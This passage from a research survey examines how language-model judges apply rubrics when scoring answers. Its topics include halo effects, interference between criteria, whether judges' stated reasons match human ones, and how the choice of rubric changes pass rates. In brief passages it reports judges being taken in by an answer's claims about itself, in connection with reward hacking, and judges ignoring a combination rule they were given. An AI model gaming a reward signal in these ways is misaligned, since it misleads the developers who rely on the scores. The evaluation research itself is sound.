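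Accuracy on a two-way choice can't be compared directly with R². If choices and errors split evenly between the two answers, 82% accuracy means a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual choices, or an R² of about 0.41. That falls in the middle of the range for the older judges, but the tests differ too much to show a trend. Feuer and colleagues gave their judges a rubric and collected all the scores in one reply, while here the attribute judgments and the overall choice came from separate calls, which leaves more room for them to differ.

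The differences between judges are unlikely to be pure noise. When Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights on separate halves of the data, the results were highly reproducible, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Two developers who use the same rubric with different judges may therefore be training on different priorities if they request a single overall score.

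The study also offers evidence against a pure halo effect, at least when judges assess attributes separately. Judges who preferred different answers still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges who preferred the same answer. If an overall preference determined the attribute judgments, judges who disagreed about the better answer would also disagree about the attributes. For one pair of answers about home workouts, the judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all 19 rated the same answer as more specific. These figures exclude comparisons in which a judge gave a different verdict when the answers swapped places.

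Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When judges preferred different answers, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time. They may have chosen different winners because they disagreed about correctness, or each judge may have found its preferred answer more correct because it preferred it.

Giving judges a rubric did not make their overall choices easier to predict from their attribute judgments. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted the dataset's reference labels. All four then agreed with those labels more often, but their earlier attribute judgments predicted their new choices slightly less well than their old ones, falling from 77.1% to 74.2% for Qwen3.5-4B. The judges may have assessed the six attributes differently once they saw them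 as a rubric, which would make the earlier judgments a poor guide to the new choices. Even so, the result gives no reason to assume that a judge with a rubric combines its criteria in a simple, fixed way.

### Reasons written before a preference

Many reward models give no criterion scores. They write out their reasons and then state which of two answers is better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested whether such reasons match those of human experts. They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts had explained their preferences, and used GPT-5 to break each explanation into separate, concrete reasons, keeping examples with three to seven. Each model under test had to list five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another language model then matched the two lists, pairing each model reason with at most one human reason.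 The measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human reasons that the model recovered:

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S_i}{|H_i|}$$

H_i is the set of human reasons for example i. Each match scores between 0 and 1, and S_i is the highest total score that any such pairing achieves.

None of the 19 models released over roughly the previous year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 40%. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in their reasons. For example, the consistency of OpenAI's o3-mini was almost 50% lower than that of o3, although their accuracy was similar. In one case, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters, and both models chose the answer that the expert preferred. The reasons o3 gave were that the other answer was too long and left out the product's name. The reasons o3-mini gave were that the winner used emoji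 and described its advertisements as "Under 100 Characters". It accepted the answer's description of itself, much as the judges in the earlier reward-hacking example accepted claims of relevance.

A model can score below 40% even when fewer than 60% of its reasons are wrong, because two experts would also write different lists, and a model limited to five reasons cannot recover all of a list of seven.

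Wang and colleagues trained a reward model by rewarding it only for matching the human preference, and its reasons got worse. Its consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of reasons in which it praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The Rubric-ARM judge described earlier learns from a similar reward, so its explanations could get worse in the same way.

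Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the correct preference by a reward for matching the human reasons, so the model had to do well on both to earn a high reward. Consistency rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost vanished. The reward model also trained a better policy, which scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the reward model that had learned from preferences alone. Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

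### Do the reasons support or produce the verdict?

A judge may have good reasons that an expert did not mention, or repeat an expert's reasons and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore assess a judge's reasons without comparing them to human ones. Their system, DeCert, checks whether the judge's claims are sound, cover the important differences between the answers, and support the verdict.

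DeCert's test of support comes close to checking whether a verdict follows from criterion scores. Each criterion has a fixed weight and a comparison value from −1 (answer B is better) to +1 (answer A is better). DeCert adds up the weighted values that the judge's verified reasons establish and assumes that any other criterion counts fully against the verdict. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judge prefers A and shows only that A is better on correctness and following instructions. In the worst case, B is better on the other two criteria, and the sum is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. This is still positive, so the reasons support the verdict. If the judge had shown only that A was more correct, the worst case would be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and the verdict would need further support.

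Sun and colleagues used these checks to train two small judges to prefer better-justified verdicts. The share of reasons whose conclusions did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The researchers also changed an important point in some answers and checked whether the judge's reasons changed with it. For the judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, the reasons reflected the edit in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5% before training.

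These results show that the reasons became more logical and more responsive to the answers, but not that the reasons produced the verdict. A judge could choose an answer first and then find sound, relevant arguments for it, perhaps even the same ones an expert would give. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish whether the explanations reflect how the model decides. Wang and colleagues suspected from the one-sided praise in the earlier experiment that their model often chose a winner before justifying it, but a model might also write one-sided praise because nothing in its training rewarded comparing the answers.

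A more direct test would edit the reasons instead of the answers. Researchers could stop a judge just before its verdict, reverse one or more of the reasons it has written, and let it continue. If the verdict stays the same even after every reason for it has been changed to a reason against it, the written reasons did not determine it.

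## Does one impression spread across the criteria?

Feuer and colleagues found strong correlations between criteria. One point of comparison is how strongly scores on different criteria correlate when trained people apply the same rubric to the same work.

### Essay judges and trained raters

Sunkavalli made this comparison with 12 language models, including versions of Claude, Llama, Qwen and Amazon's Nova. The models scored 977 school essays in Portuguese, written as practice for Brazil's national exam, and 1,400 in English. For each Portuguese essay, a model gave scores on all five of the exam's criteria in one reply. The reply was limited to 100 tokens, which was too short for the model to reason in writing first. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the main data.

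To remove the warranted correlation, the study used a model of the kind introduced earlier. For essay n, judge j, criterion d and repetition r, it sets the odds of a score at step k of the scale against the step below:

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \lambda_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here θ is the essay's quality, λ the judge's strictness, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ a small shift for the repetition and τ the difficulty of reaching that step. Sunkavalli divided each residual by its expected spread, correlated each judge's residuals for every pair of criteria and averaged the ten results. An average of zero would mean that a surprisingly generous score on one criterion doesn't help predict whether the others are also generous.

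The judges' residual correlations averaged 0.264, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli compared them with trained people who had scored two sets of English essays trait by trait. The human scorers' residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, or 0.148 on average. The judges' average was 0.116 higher, just over the margin of 0.10 that the study had fixed in advance.

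But the judges and the people had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model per set to everyone's scores. The result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
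| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge's halo value exceeded the higher of the two human raters' values on either set. This doesn't prove that language models have less halo than people, because the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from all the scores, and far more of the raters were judges than people. If both people liked an essay more than the judges did, their scores on every trait would exceed the prediction, and the calculation would count their disagreement with the majority as halo. That may be why the same people had much lower values when the model used only human scores. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that a first result in the judges' favour might not have prompted the check.

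A further experiment compared judges with themselves instead of with people. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, this time with a separate call for each criterion. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The essays were the same, so their real qualities can't explain the drop. Chance variation might explain some of it. If a judge happens to score high in one reply, all five scores in that reply rise together, whereas five separate replies vary independently. The experiment was not in the original plan and tested only judges that gave scores without written reasoning.

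### Separating the qualities of a summary

In a study of news summaries, two LLM judges distinguished between the criteria about as sharply as experts did. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, an older benchmark. The models scored coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated every summary on the same four criteria.

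Haldar and colleagues used Krippendorff's α, which normally measures how well two raters agree. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They treated two criteria as if they were two raters of the same summaries, so a high α means that someone gave each summary nearly the same score on both criteria.

| Source of the scores | Average α over six pairs | Average size, ignoring sign | Highest pair |
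|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The crowd workers rated the four criteria almost as if they were one general quality. The judges didn't, but they grouped the criteria differently from the experts. For example, consistency and fluency tended to rise and fall together in the experts' ratings (α = 0.43) but to move in opposite directions in Gemma's (α = −0.42).

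A low α is weaker evidence against halo than it looks, because α depends on the level of the scores as well as on whether they rise and fall together. Suppose a judge gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3 for fluency and 3, 4 and 5 for consistency. The scores correlate perfectly, as they would if one impression determined both, yet α is about −0.05 because of the constant two-point gap. Gemma and Qwen did mark fluency much more strictly than consistency.

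On the same benchmark, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found a different result for an older model, GPT-3.5, whose scores on different criteria correlated with each other significantly more than human scores did. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on language models as judges, calls this a problem of discriminant validity, meaning that a score meant for one quality partly measures another. Newer models may have improved, but the two results can't be compared directly because they use different measures.

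Haldar and colleagues also examined the judges' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features. For each criterion, they picked out the features that were active mainly on summaries that experts had rated well, or mainly on those they had rated badly. Sets picked for the same criterion on two halves of the data shared 86% of their features for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. Sets for different criteria shared only 62% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen.

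The researchers take this as a sign that the judges apply the criteria separately. But they used different expert ratings to pick the features for each criterion, so the feature sets would differ even if the judge's internal activity were the same whichever criterion the prompt named. Using the experts' fluency ratings to pick features from activity recorded under the coherence prompt would help to rule this out.

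### Interference between criteria

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measured rubric interference by changing the list of criteria in the four ways described earlier. The judges were three sizes of Qwen3 and one Llama model. They scored medical conversations from HealthBench, where each criterion is either met or not; science answers from ResearchQA, with scores from 0 to 4; and general answers from FLASK, with three fixed criteria and scores from 1 to 5.

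The main test compares the verdict on each criterion when it is judged alone with the verdict when the criteria are judged together. On HealthBench, 88.7% of the verdicts from Qwen3-32B, the largest judge, were the same both ways. But the full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of the samples.

The two figures are compatible because one changed verdict is enough to spoil a match. The researchers used at most ten criteria per sample. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would do so about 30% of the time:

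$$0.887^{10} \approx 0.30$$

Repeated runs agree on individual criteria 98% of the time, so by the same calculation, about 82% of ten-criterion lists would be identical between runs. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the mismatch.

On HealthBench, most of the disagreement with the isolated verdicts arose when Qwen3-32B judged a criterion alongside only one other. Agreement was 89.5% with two criteria and 88.4% with eight. On ResearchQA, the average gap between isolated and joint scores grew with the number of criteria, from 0.20 points with two to 0.36 with eight.

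Subsetting compares the scores criteria get in a short list with the scores the same criteria get in a longer list. This can show whether criteria interfere with each other more as a rubric grows, without treating the scores from judging each criterion alone as the standard.

**Reordering and adding unrelated criteria.** Both changes disturbed Qwen3-32B about as much as the move from one criterion to the full list. Each cell gives the share of single verdicts that stayed the same, followed by the share of samples in which every verdict did:

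| Change to the list | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion to the full list | 88.7% / 36% | 72.0% / 25% | 70.1% / 41% |
| New order | 90.0% / 42% | 74.0% / 22% | 70.3% / 45% |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2% / 42% | 72.6% / 20% | 69.4% / 43% |

Reordering the criteria doesn't change their content, so one criterion clarifying another can't explain all of these changed verdicts. Some verdicts may be so close to the borderline that almost any change to the prompt flips them.

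Criteria can interfere with one another without a halo effect. A halo effect comes from the answer and pushes verdicts in the same direction, whereas interference comes from the list of criteria and can push them in any direction. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B scored a plausible but imprecise and unsourced answer to a fill-in-the-blank question. When it judged one criterion at a time, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it judged all three together, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, so the summed score alone would not show that comprehension had risen and factuality had fallen.

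Interference can also produce halo, because a judge that writes its analyses one after another can draw on the earlier ones. The researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the preceding text, in ten samples from Qwen3-14B. The analysis of the second criterion gave 16.8% of its attention to the analysis of the first. A favourable first analysis could therefore make later ones more favourable. This would fit the essay experiment, in which separate calls halved the residual correlation, although those judges wrote only scores.

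### Training a judge to ignore the rest of the list

The same researchers propose a remedy called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment, or SARA. It trains the judge to analyse each criterion in a full list as it would analyse that criterion alone. The judge's own isolated judgments serve as the target, so the method needs no human labels and no stronger model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge reads the answer and the full rubric, and writes an analysis and a verdict for every criterion. The program shuffles the list and sometimes adds criteria from unrelated conversations.
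2. The program cuts the text into one analysis per criterion.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, rereads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. At every token, it assigns probabilities to what should come next. The teacher's weights follow the judge's slowly, which keeps the target stable.
4. Training moves the judge's probabilities for the analyses towards the teacher's.
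5. For verdicts and formatting, training keeps the judge close to what the teacher predicts with the full rubric in view. Without this step, the judge soon lost the ability to write in the required format.

The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t \in A_i} D\left(p_t \,\|\, q_t^{(i)}\right) + 0.4\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} D'\left(p_t \,\|\, q_t\right)$$

A_i contains the tokens in the analysis of criterion i, A contains the tokens in all the analyses, and S contains the tokens in the verdicts and formatting. The judge's probabilities are p. The teacher's probabilities are q⁽ⁱ⁾ when it sees only criterion i and q when it sees the full rubric. D and D′ measure how much two sets of probabilities differ.

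This formula doesn't directly push a verdict towards the isolated one. Training acts on the analyses, but the verdicts also became more consistent, which suggests that what a judge writes about a criterion affects its verdict. Editing the written reasons, as proposed earlier, would be a stronger test, because training also changes the weights that produce the verdicts.

The table shows how often single verdicts matched between isolated and joint judging, before and after training:

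| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 71.1% → 85.3% | 60.9% → 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.4% → 91.4% | 72.0% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 76.8% → 90.0% | 72.2% → 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 72.0% → 88.0% | 70.1% → 83.6% |

For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, the share of samples in which every verdict matched rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-14B, trained only on ResearchQA, also improved on FLASK, from 72.2% to 82.0%.

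The exception is Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where the share of fully matching samples stayed at 36%. The researchers attribute this to the judge already being consistent and to yes-or-no verdicts providing a coarser training signal than scores. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-14B began only slightly lower and still gained three points on the same yes-or-no verdicts. Chance may also play a part, because the researchers tested on only a tenth of the 500 HealthBench samples, and about 50 samples are too few to measure small changes reliably.

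Greater consistency did not always mean greater accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, on 77.3% of HealthBench verdicts when it judged the criteria together and 72.9% when it judged them separately. Training pulled its joint verdicts towards the isolated ones, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. Llama's agreement rose from 72.6% to 75.5%. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria sometimes provide useful context, and that SARA can't distinguish this from harmful interference.

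The method also works less well for judges that reason at length before they answer. In this mode, training raised Qwen3-14B's share of fully matching samples on ResearchQA from 22% to 29%, compared with an increase from 23% to 52% in the ordinary mode. These judges often discuss several criteria in one paragraph, so the program can't cleanly separate the text by criterion.

### Accuracy and cost of separate calls

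If interference and halo seriously distorted scores, judging each criterion in isolation should be more accurate than judging them together. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with three recent low-cost judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge made 5,003 criterion judgments in both modes, which they compared with human judgments. The work being judged came from nine panels, or samples of human-scored work, including chemistry exam answers, medical chats, learners' essays and dialogues.

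Neither mode was generally more accurate. Joint judging was more accurate in 13 of the 27 combinations of judge and panel, less accurate in 11 and equally accurate in 3. After correction for the 27 tests, only two differences remained significant. Both were on the learners' essays, where joint judging raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and Gemini's by 6.1.

| Judge | Change in accuracy with joint judging | Same, without learners' essays | Cost of isolated judging | Cost of joint judging |
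|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini | +1.4 points | −0.7 points | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek | +0.3 points | +1.2 points | $4.18 | $3.40 |

The gain on the essays may come more from reduced strictness than from halo. Luna scored them an average of 1.28 levels below the human raters in isolated judging and 1.05 levels below in joint judging. With joint judging, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Luna may have become more lenient on every trait, or its scores for different traits may have moved closer together, but accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

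Isolated judging needed almost five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Much of the cost comes from the text a judge writes about each criterion, which it has to write in either mode. Luna's and DeepSeek's providers also charged less for the instructions repeated in each request. The cost ratio depends on the length of the rubric. For Gemini, it was 1.33 on medical chats with two criteria each and 2.47 on dialogues with about ten.

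Many individual verdicts can change even when overall accuracy stays similar. Luna gave a different verdict in the two modes 24.3% of the time, DeepSeek 22.6% and Gemini 11.6%. Much of this variation was random, because repeating identical joint requests on a tenth of the material changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts. On that same material, switching modes changed more verdicts than repeating the request did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. Without repeated runs, a developer could easily mistake a judge's instability for severe interference.

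Separate calls could still improve a summed score without making any single verdict more accurate. Suppose that a rubric has five criteria of equal weight, that each score has an error with variance σ², and that the errors on any two criteria correlate at ρ. The error in the normalized sum then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{5}\,(1 + 4\rho)$$

Errors on individual criteria partly cancel out in the total if they are independent, but add up if they share a direction. In the essay study, separate calls lowered the residuals' ρ from 0.31 to 0.16. If we treat the residuals as errors, the variance would fall from 0.45σ² to 0.33σ², making the typical error in the total about 14% smaller. Training uses the total, so accuracy on single criteria is not enough to choose between the two modes.

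### Editing one property of an answer

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) made edits to 1,500 answers, with each edit meant to change the verdict on one criterion. An edit might remove required information, alter a fact or leave out a safety warning. The researchers scored each edited answer on every criterion and kept it only if the intended verdict changed and all the others stayed the same.

They obtained a usable edit for 1,498 of the 1,500. A scorer that passed or failed whole answers on a general impression could not have produced this result, because no edit would have changed one verdict alone. A weaker halo effect could still be common. The filter discards every edit that changed another verdict, so the number of successes doesn't show how often edits did so.

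Even a careful edit changes more than the criterion it targets. Skalnes and colleagues had a language model edit medical answers to fail one criterion. The model changed about 60 words, although the criteria averaged fewer than 25, and the answers shrank to 92% of their original length. Edits designed to pass a criterion changed about 30 words and made the answers longer. Because these side effects are so large, the comparison with an irrelevant deletion, described earlier, is important.

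Another way to separate the criteria is to write answers that are good in one respect and bad in another. For Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic conversations that includes deliberate conflicts, such as natural-sounding replies that are factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion in a separate call. It matched 87% of the reference labels for factual accuracy, and its chance-corrected agreement on naturalness was 0.72 out of 1. A judge that relied on a single impression would struggle to rate both criteria correctly when they conflict. But these figures cover all 100 conversations, so good results on the easier ones could hide a halo effect on those with conflicts.

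An editing experiment also needs a judge that detects the intended change. Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges could detect edits to scientific claims. For example, a claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" can be exaggerated by widening its scope to all basins, or by strengthening it to "substantially and consistently improves performance". All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength, by an average of 12 percentage points. If a judge misses the intended change, unchanged verdicts on the other criteria don't show that it judges each criterion independently.

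### What separate calls leave in place

In isolated judging, the judge sees only one criterion at a time but still sees the whole answer. Fluent, confident prose can therefore make it lenient about criterion A, the emergency advice, even when it scores A alone. In training, the model then gets false credit for that advice. In the essay experiment, a median residual correlation of 0.16 remained even with a separate call for each criterion. Some of that correlation may be warranted because the essay criteria overlap, but some may come from this halo effect.

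SARA can't remove this halo effect either. Its teacher judges each criterion separately but still reads the whole answer, so the judge learns to reproduce any effect that an overall impression has on the teacher's judgments.

A developer could give each criterion to a different judge, as Lai and colleagues did with human essay raters. That helps only if the judges have different weaknesses. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on the seven panels that used graded scales. These judges may share a convention about how strictly to score, or the same features of an answer may sway them all.

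Showing the judge only the relevant passage would remove more of the impression. This could work for "names warning signs", where the judge needs to see only the list. It's harder for "tells the user to seek emergency care", because a person or program must first search the whole answer for the advice, and may miss it or accept something that only resembles it.

Researchers could measure the remaining halo by keeping the medical content of an answer fixed and making only the prose clumsier. The judge would assess criterion A in its own call, several times for each version. If the clumsy version passes less often, and people confirm that both versions give the same advice equally clearly, the writing quality has affected a verdict about medical content. Interference from other criteria can't be the cause, because the prompt contains only criterion A.

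## Does changing the rubric change the score?

If an overall impression alone decided the score, rewriting the rubric would change the score little. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the score changes. Language models graded a fixed set of reports with planted flaws, while the researchers varied the rubric's content, its presentation and the judge.

### Planted flaws in security reports

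The reports describe security weaknesses in 12 fictional cloud-computing systems. In one system, anyone on the internet can open a folder of payroll files, and the logging that would record who did so is turned off. Each system had two correct reports and four with one flaw each, such as a missed weakness or an invented one. The judge also received an inventory of each system, so it could check every claim.

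The researchers wrote six criteria for each system by hand, and Claude Opus 5.5 generated a separate list of twelve. A report passed only if it met every criterion. This all-must-pass rule is stricter than a weighted sum, under which a report that fails one criterion can still earn most of the points. The table shows how many of the 24 correct reports passed when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, averaged over two runs:

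| Presentation | Hand-written criteria | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| List, with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, with a single verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| List, with each criterion scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

The judge failed every flawed report in all six conditions. With the generated criteria, it also failed nearly every correct report, mostly because those criteria required things that weren't part of the task. For example, one generated criterion required reports on the payroll system to recommend closing the open folder, but the correct reports describe the folder without recommending that. When the judge used only the eight most important generated criteria, it still passed just 2.1% of correct reports.

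Changing the judge made little difference. Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 all passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports with the hand-written list and 0% to 4.2% with the generated list. There were 24 correct reports, so 4.2 points is one report.

The judge caught more flawed reports when the rubric had more hand-written criteria. With two criteria it failed 52.1% of the flawed reports, with four 74.0% and with six all of them, and each time it passed 95.8% of the correct reports. Without any rubric, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that missed a weakness: 75.0% for Opus, 83.3% for Haiku and 100% for Sonnet. Those reports contain nothing false, and nobody had told the judges to look for omissions.

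Later revisions of the rubrics, tested on a larger set of reports, raised some pass rates and lowered others. Under one generated rubric, 5.6% of correct reports passed. After Opus revised it using 36 reports labelled as pass or fail, more than 80% passed. When Opus reviewed the hand-written rubric for gaps and ambiguities, without labels, the pass rate fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a similar weakness in generated rubrics. On 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average.

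### When the judge matters more

When a rubric is vague, the score depends more on the judge. Asgari and colleagues also had the judges rate each report from 1 to 5 on three general qualities, such as completeness, and passed only reports with top marks. With Haiku as the judge, 12.5% of the correct reports passed, compared with 56.2% for Sonnet and 79.2% for Opus. The result depended on how readily each model gave a 5.

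Those three judges all belong to one model family, so the small differences under specific criteria may not hold for other models. *RubricEval* (2026) had three judges, including two OpenAI models, score the same answers to instructions. When the judges assessed the whole checklist at once without reasoning first, the scores ranged from 55% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for GPT-4o. When they reasoned about each criterion separately, the range narrowed to 62–74%. Using specific criteria and judging each one separately may therefore make the score depend less on the judge, but a 12-point gap is still large for a training reward.

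The scoring format can also affect scores in ways that a pass rate doesn't show. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared five scoring formats across three judges. The format explained 97% to 99% of the differences in how the scores were structured, and the judge explained less than 0.5%. On yes-or-no and five-point scales, the judges used at least two thirds of the scale's capacity to separate answers, but on a 100-point scale they used only 7% to 10%. Switching to a 100-point scale to get a finer reward may therefore add few distinctions.

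### The same ten criteria as a list and as a paragraph

Asgari and colleagues found one case in which presentation changed the result greatly. They took 160 model-written answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked statements that the source text didn't support. Half the answers were faithful to their sources. Opus wrote ten general criteria, ordered by importance, and Sonnet applied them under the all-must-pass rule:

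| Rubric | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 criteria | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| First 6 criteria | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 criteria | 41.2% | 95.0% |

When the judge read the same ten criteria as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers.

Small errors add up quickly under an all-must-pass rule. If criterion j wrongly fails a share e_j of correct answers, and errors on different criteria are independent, the share of correct answers that pass is

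$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - e_j)$$

If an answer must pass all ten criteria, and each criterion independently fails 5% of correct answers, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct answers pass, though no single criterion looks faulty. If the score is instead the mean of the ten verdicts, the same errors lower the average score of correct answers only from 1 to 0.95.

The 60% figure assumes that the ten criteria make errors independently. The pass rate would be 95% if all ten failed the same answers and 50% if no two failed the same one. On RAGTruth, the errors overlapped more than independent errors would. Of the 40 faithful answers to questions, one criterion failed about 21 or 22, a second 15 to 17 and a third 11 to 14. If these errors were independent, only about 19% of the answers would pass those three criteria, but 33.8% passed all ten.

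The judge's errors fall on the same answers at least partly because some criteria overlap. For example, one question asks why Oracle has two chief executives, and a faithful answer says that the founder stepped down and two people replaced him. The judge failed this answer on two similar criteria, one against inferences that go beyond the source and one against answers that the source doesn't support. A halo effect could also make errors fall on the same answers, which would raise the pass rate if each criterion's error rate stayed the same.

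Asgari and colleagues attribute the gap between 41% and 75% to how the verdicts combine. A judge that reads a paragraph can overlook one borderline inference, whereas with the list, that inference causes a failure. This would also explain why the paragraph made no difference with the security reports, where a missing recommendation is missing under either presentation. But answering a separate question about each criterion may also make the judge read it more literally. Applying a more lenient rule to the existing verdicts would help separate the two explanations. The researchers did this with one of the generated security rubrics, and allowing a report to fail one criterion raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%.

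A judge that combines criteria itself may not follow the rule it was given. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told judges which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to work this out from the answers. They instructed the judges to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judges were to report that the rubric didn't decide.

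Six open-weight models, run without reasoning, made no mistakes when one answer was clearly ahead or the two were equal, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the two swapped places, and every one of those choices followed the majority of criteria, which the prompt had forbidden. The three models tested with reasoning broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Adding up the verdicts with ordinary code avoids the problem entirely.

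### Exam grading with and without a rubric

Evidence from a second task also suggests that a good scoring standard makes judges interchangeable. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two relatively cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, along with an empty answer sheet and one containing the official answers.

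The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. Increasing Luna's reasoning effort raised its answers' marks by up to 0.143 of full marks, but increasing a judge's reasoning effort changed its average mark by no more than 0.006. The larger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, agreed with the cheap judges' consensus as closely as the cheap judges agreed with one another.

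Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that reflects differences between answers:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

A low value can mean that judges disagree, or that they give every answer nearly the same mark. Both can happen when a rubric is missing, so Lin compared the same answers to twelve of the questions under three conditions:

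| What the judge received | ICC | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and any official answer | 0.880 | – |
| Any official answer, without criteria | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Without either, the judges gave marks that differed from those they had agreed on with the full rubric, and the judges that reasoned less differed more. They could still tell good answers from bad when they could solve the mathematics question themselves. When they could only check against the official answer, the differences in marks between answers shrank to about a third of their former size.

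Removing only the criteria had no measurable effect. Lin concludes that the judge relies almost entirely on the official answer, but did not test the criteria without that answer. The criteria may have contained much of the same information, in which case either one would have been enough. This matters for training, where the judge may see only the rubric. In the sodium bicarbonate example from Gunjal and colleagues, the recommended dose is a criterion, so the rubric contains part of the reference answer.

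The security experiment suggests that criteria add something when they supply a standard missing from the judges' other material. Its judges always had the inventory, which lists the facts about a system, but only the criteria specified which of those facts a report must mention. For essays, which have no official answer, Lin found that the six sets of answers scored within 0.04 of one another at every level of guidance. Because no human marked them, it is unclear whether the sets were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart, even with a rubric of 26 levels.

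### Predicting verdicts without the answer

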